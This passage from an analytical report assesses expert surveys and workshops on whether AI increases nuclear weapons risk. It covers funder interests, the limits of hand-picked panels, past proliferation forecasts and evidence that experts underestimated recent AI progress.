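The Vienna study, the interviews and the workshops all treat access to fissile material as the main barrier. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the workshops assumed this from the start and VCDNP was involved in two of the three. The clearest disagreement is over enrichment. Bajema and Zarka's respondents expected AI to help run a plant better, while some of Shaw's interviewees feared it would help a state build one in secret.

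The funders had interests too. The Frontier Model Forum's summary suggests that it may be better to strengthen security at nuclear sites than to focus on what AI models can do, an approach that would suit the companies that make the models. The advice may still be right, since experts with other funders also prioritise securing nuclear material. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, but the roundtable it paid for reached no conclusion on whether AI reduces or increases nuclear dangers. Ray Rothrock, a venture investor, helped pay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's study and was also one of its interviewees, as were the organisation's own chief executive and vice chair.

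*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger survey, questioned over 100 national security practitioners. The Future of Life Institute funded this one too. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. This result concerns losing control of AI, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI would help a country build a bomb.

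### What a chosen panel can tell you

The organisers of these groups invited people they considered knowledgeable rather than sampling experts at random. That is sensible for listing dangers but less so for measuring how widely experts share a view. Bajema and Zarka summarise the answers with phrases such as "most respondents agreed" and give no percentages. With 20 answers, "most" could mean as few as 11. Even if those 20 respondents had been chosen at random, a 60% majority would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

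Their survey also relied partly on agreement scales, and nobody can later check whether "somewhat agree" was correct. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, instead asked 110 specialists and 41 forecasters with strong records for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. A single outcome can't settle whether a probability was right, but comparing many such forecasts with outcomes can show whose judgement is reliable.

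In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 experts whom he and his staff had selected. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that the median forecasts were two new nuclear powers within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The highest twenty-year forecast was 50. North Korea is the only country that has become a nuclear power since the survey.

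This is a poor record, but it comes from only one survey. Some efforts to stop proliferation may also have worked because people were worried about it. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the problem and warned that his poll wasn't scientific, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it ignored the warning. Specialists who spend their careers trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons may be inclined to expect more proliferation.

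### Experts who expected too little of AI

Recent forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts expected too little progress, and the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events, expected even less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

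Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd chose which forecasts to score, but errors this large don't depend much on that choice.

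Most of the nuclear studies collected their opinions in 2025 or earlier, before these advances. Nuclear specialists could also be worse than AI researchers at judging AI, and Bajema and Zarka warn that the slow pace of their own field can lead to "dangerous complacency". Their paper lists developments that would weaken its conclusion, including models that advance science on their own, and AI has come much closer to that since they wrote. Their emphasis on large training datasets also no longer works well as a general account of what AI can do, though secret test results still matter for warheads.

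But Todd found that most forecasters were right about employment and economic output, where they expected no large effects by now and none have appeared. AI can improve very quickly at mathematics and coding because a computer can generate thousands of attempts and check many of them with little effort. Each attempt to build a physical machine, such as a centrifuge, takes new parts and more time, no matter how good the AI's advice is.

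Underestimating AI matters most for projects where most of the work happens on a computer. Suppose two projects would each take ten years without AI. Suppose also that experts expect AI to double the speed of the computer work, but AI makes that work twenty times faster.

| Share of the project done on computers | Duration experts expect | Actual duration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 years | 8.1 years | 0.9 years |
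| 80% | 6 years | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |

These figures are illustrative. A first bomb programme that has to build an enrichment plant is closer to the first row. The second row fits a long simulation study or a project to improve guidance software, both of which are mostly done by existing nuclear powers. Experts who underrated AI are therefore probably more wrong about the quality of existing arsenals than about the number of nuclear states.

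The calculation assumes that AI leaves the physical work as slow as before. Capable robots could speed it up, as Bajema and Zarka acknowledge, and so could the easier enrichment methods that some of Shaw's interviewees feared. A future survey could ask nuclear engineers and AI researchers how likely each development is and when it might happen.
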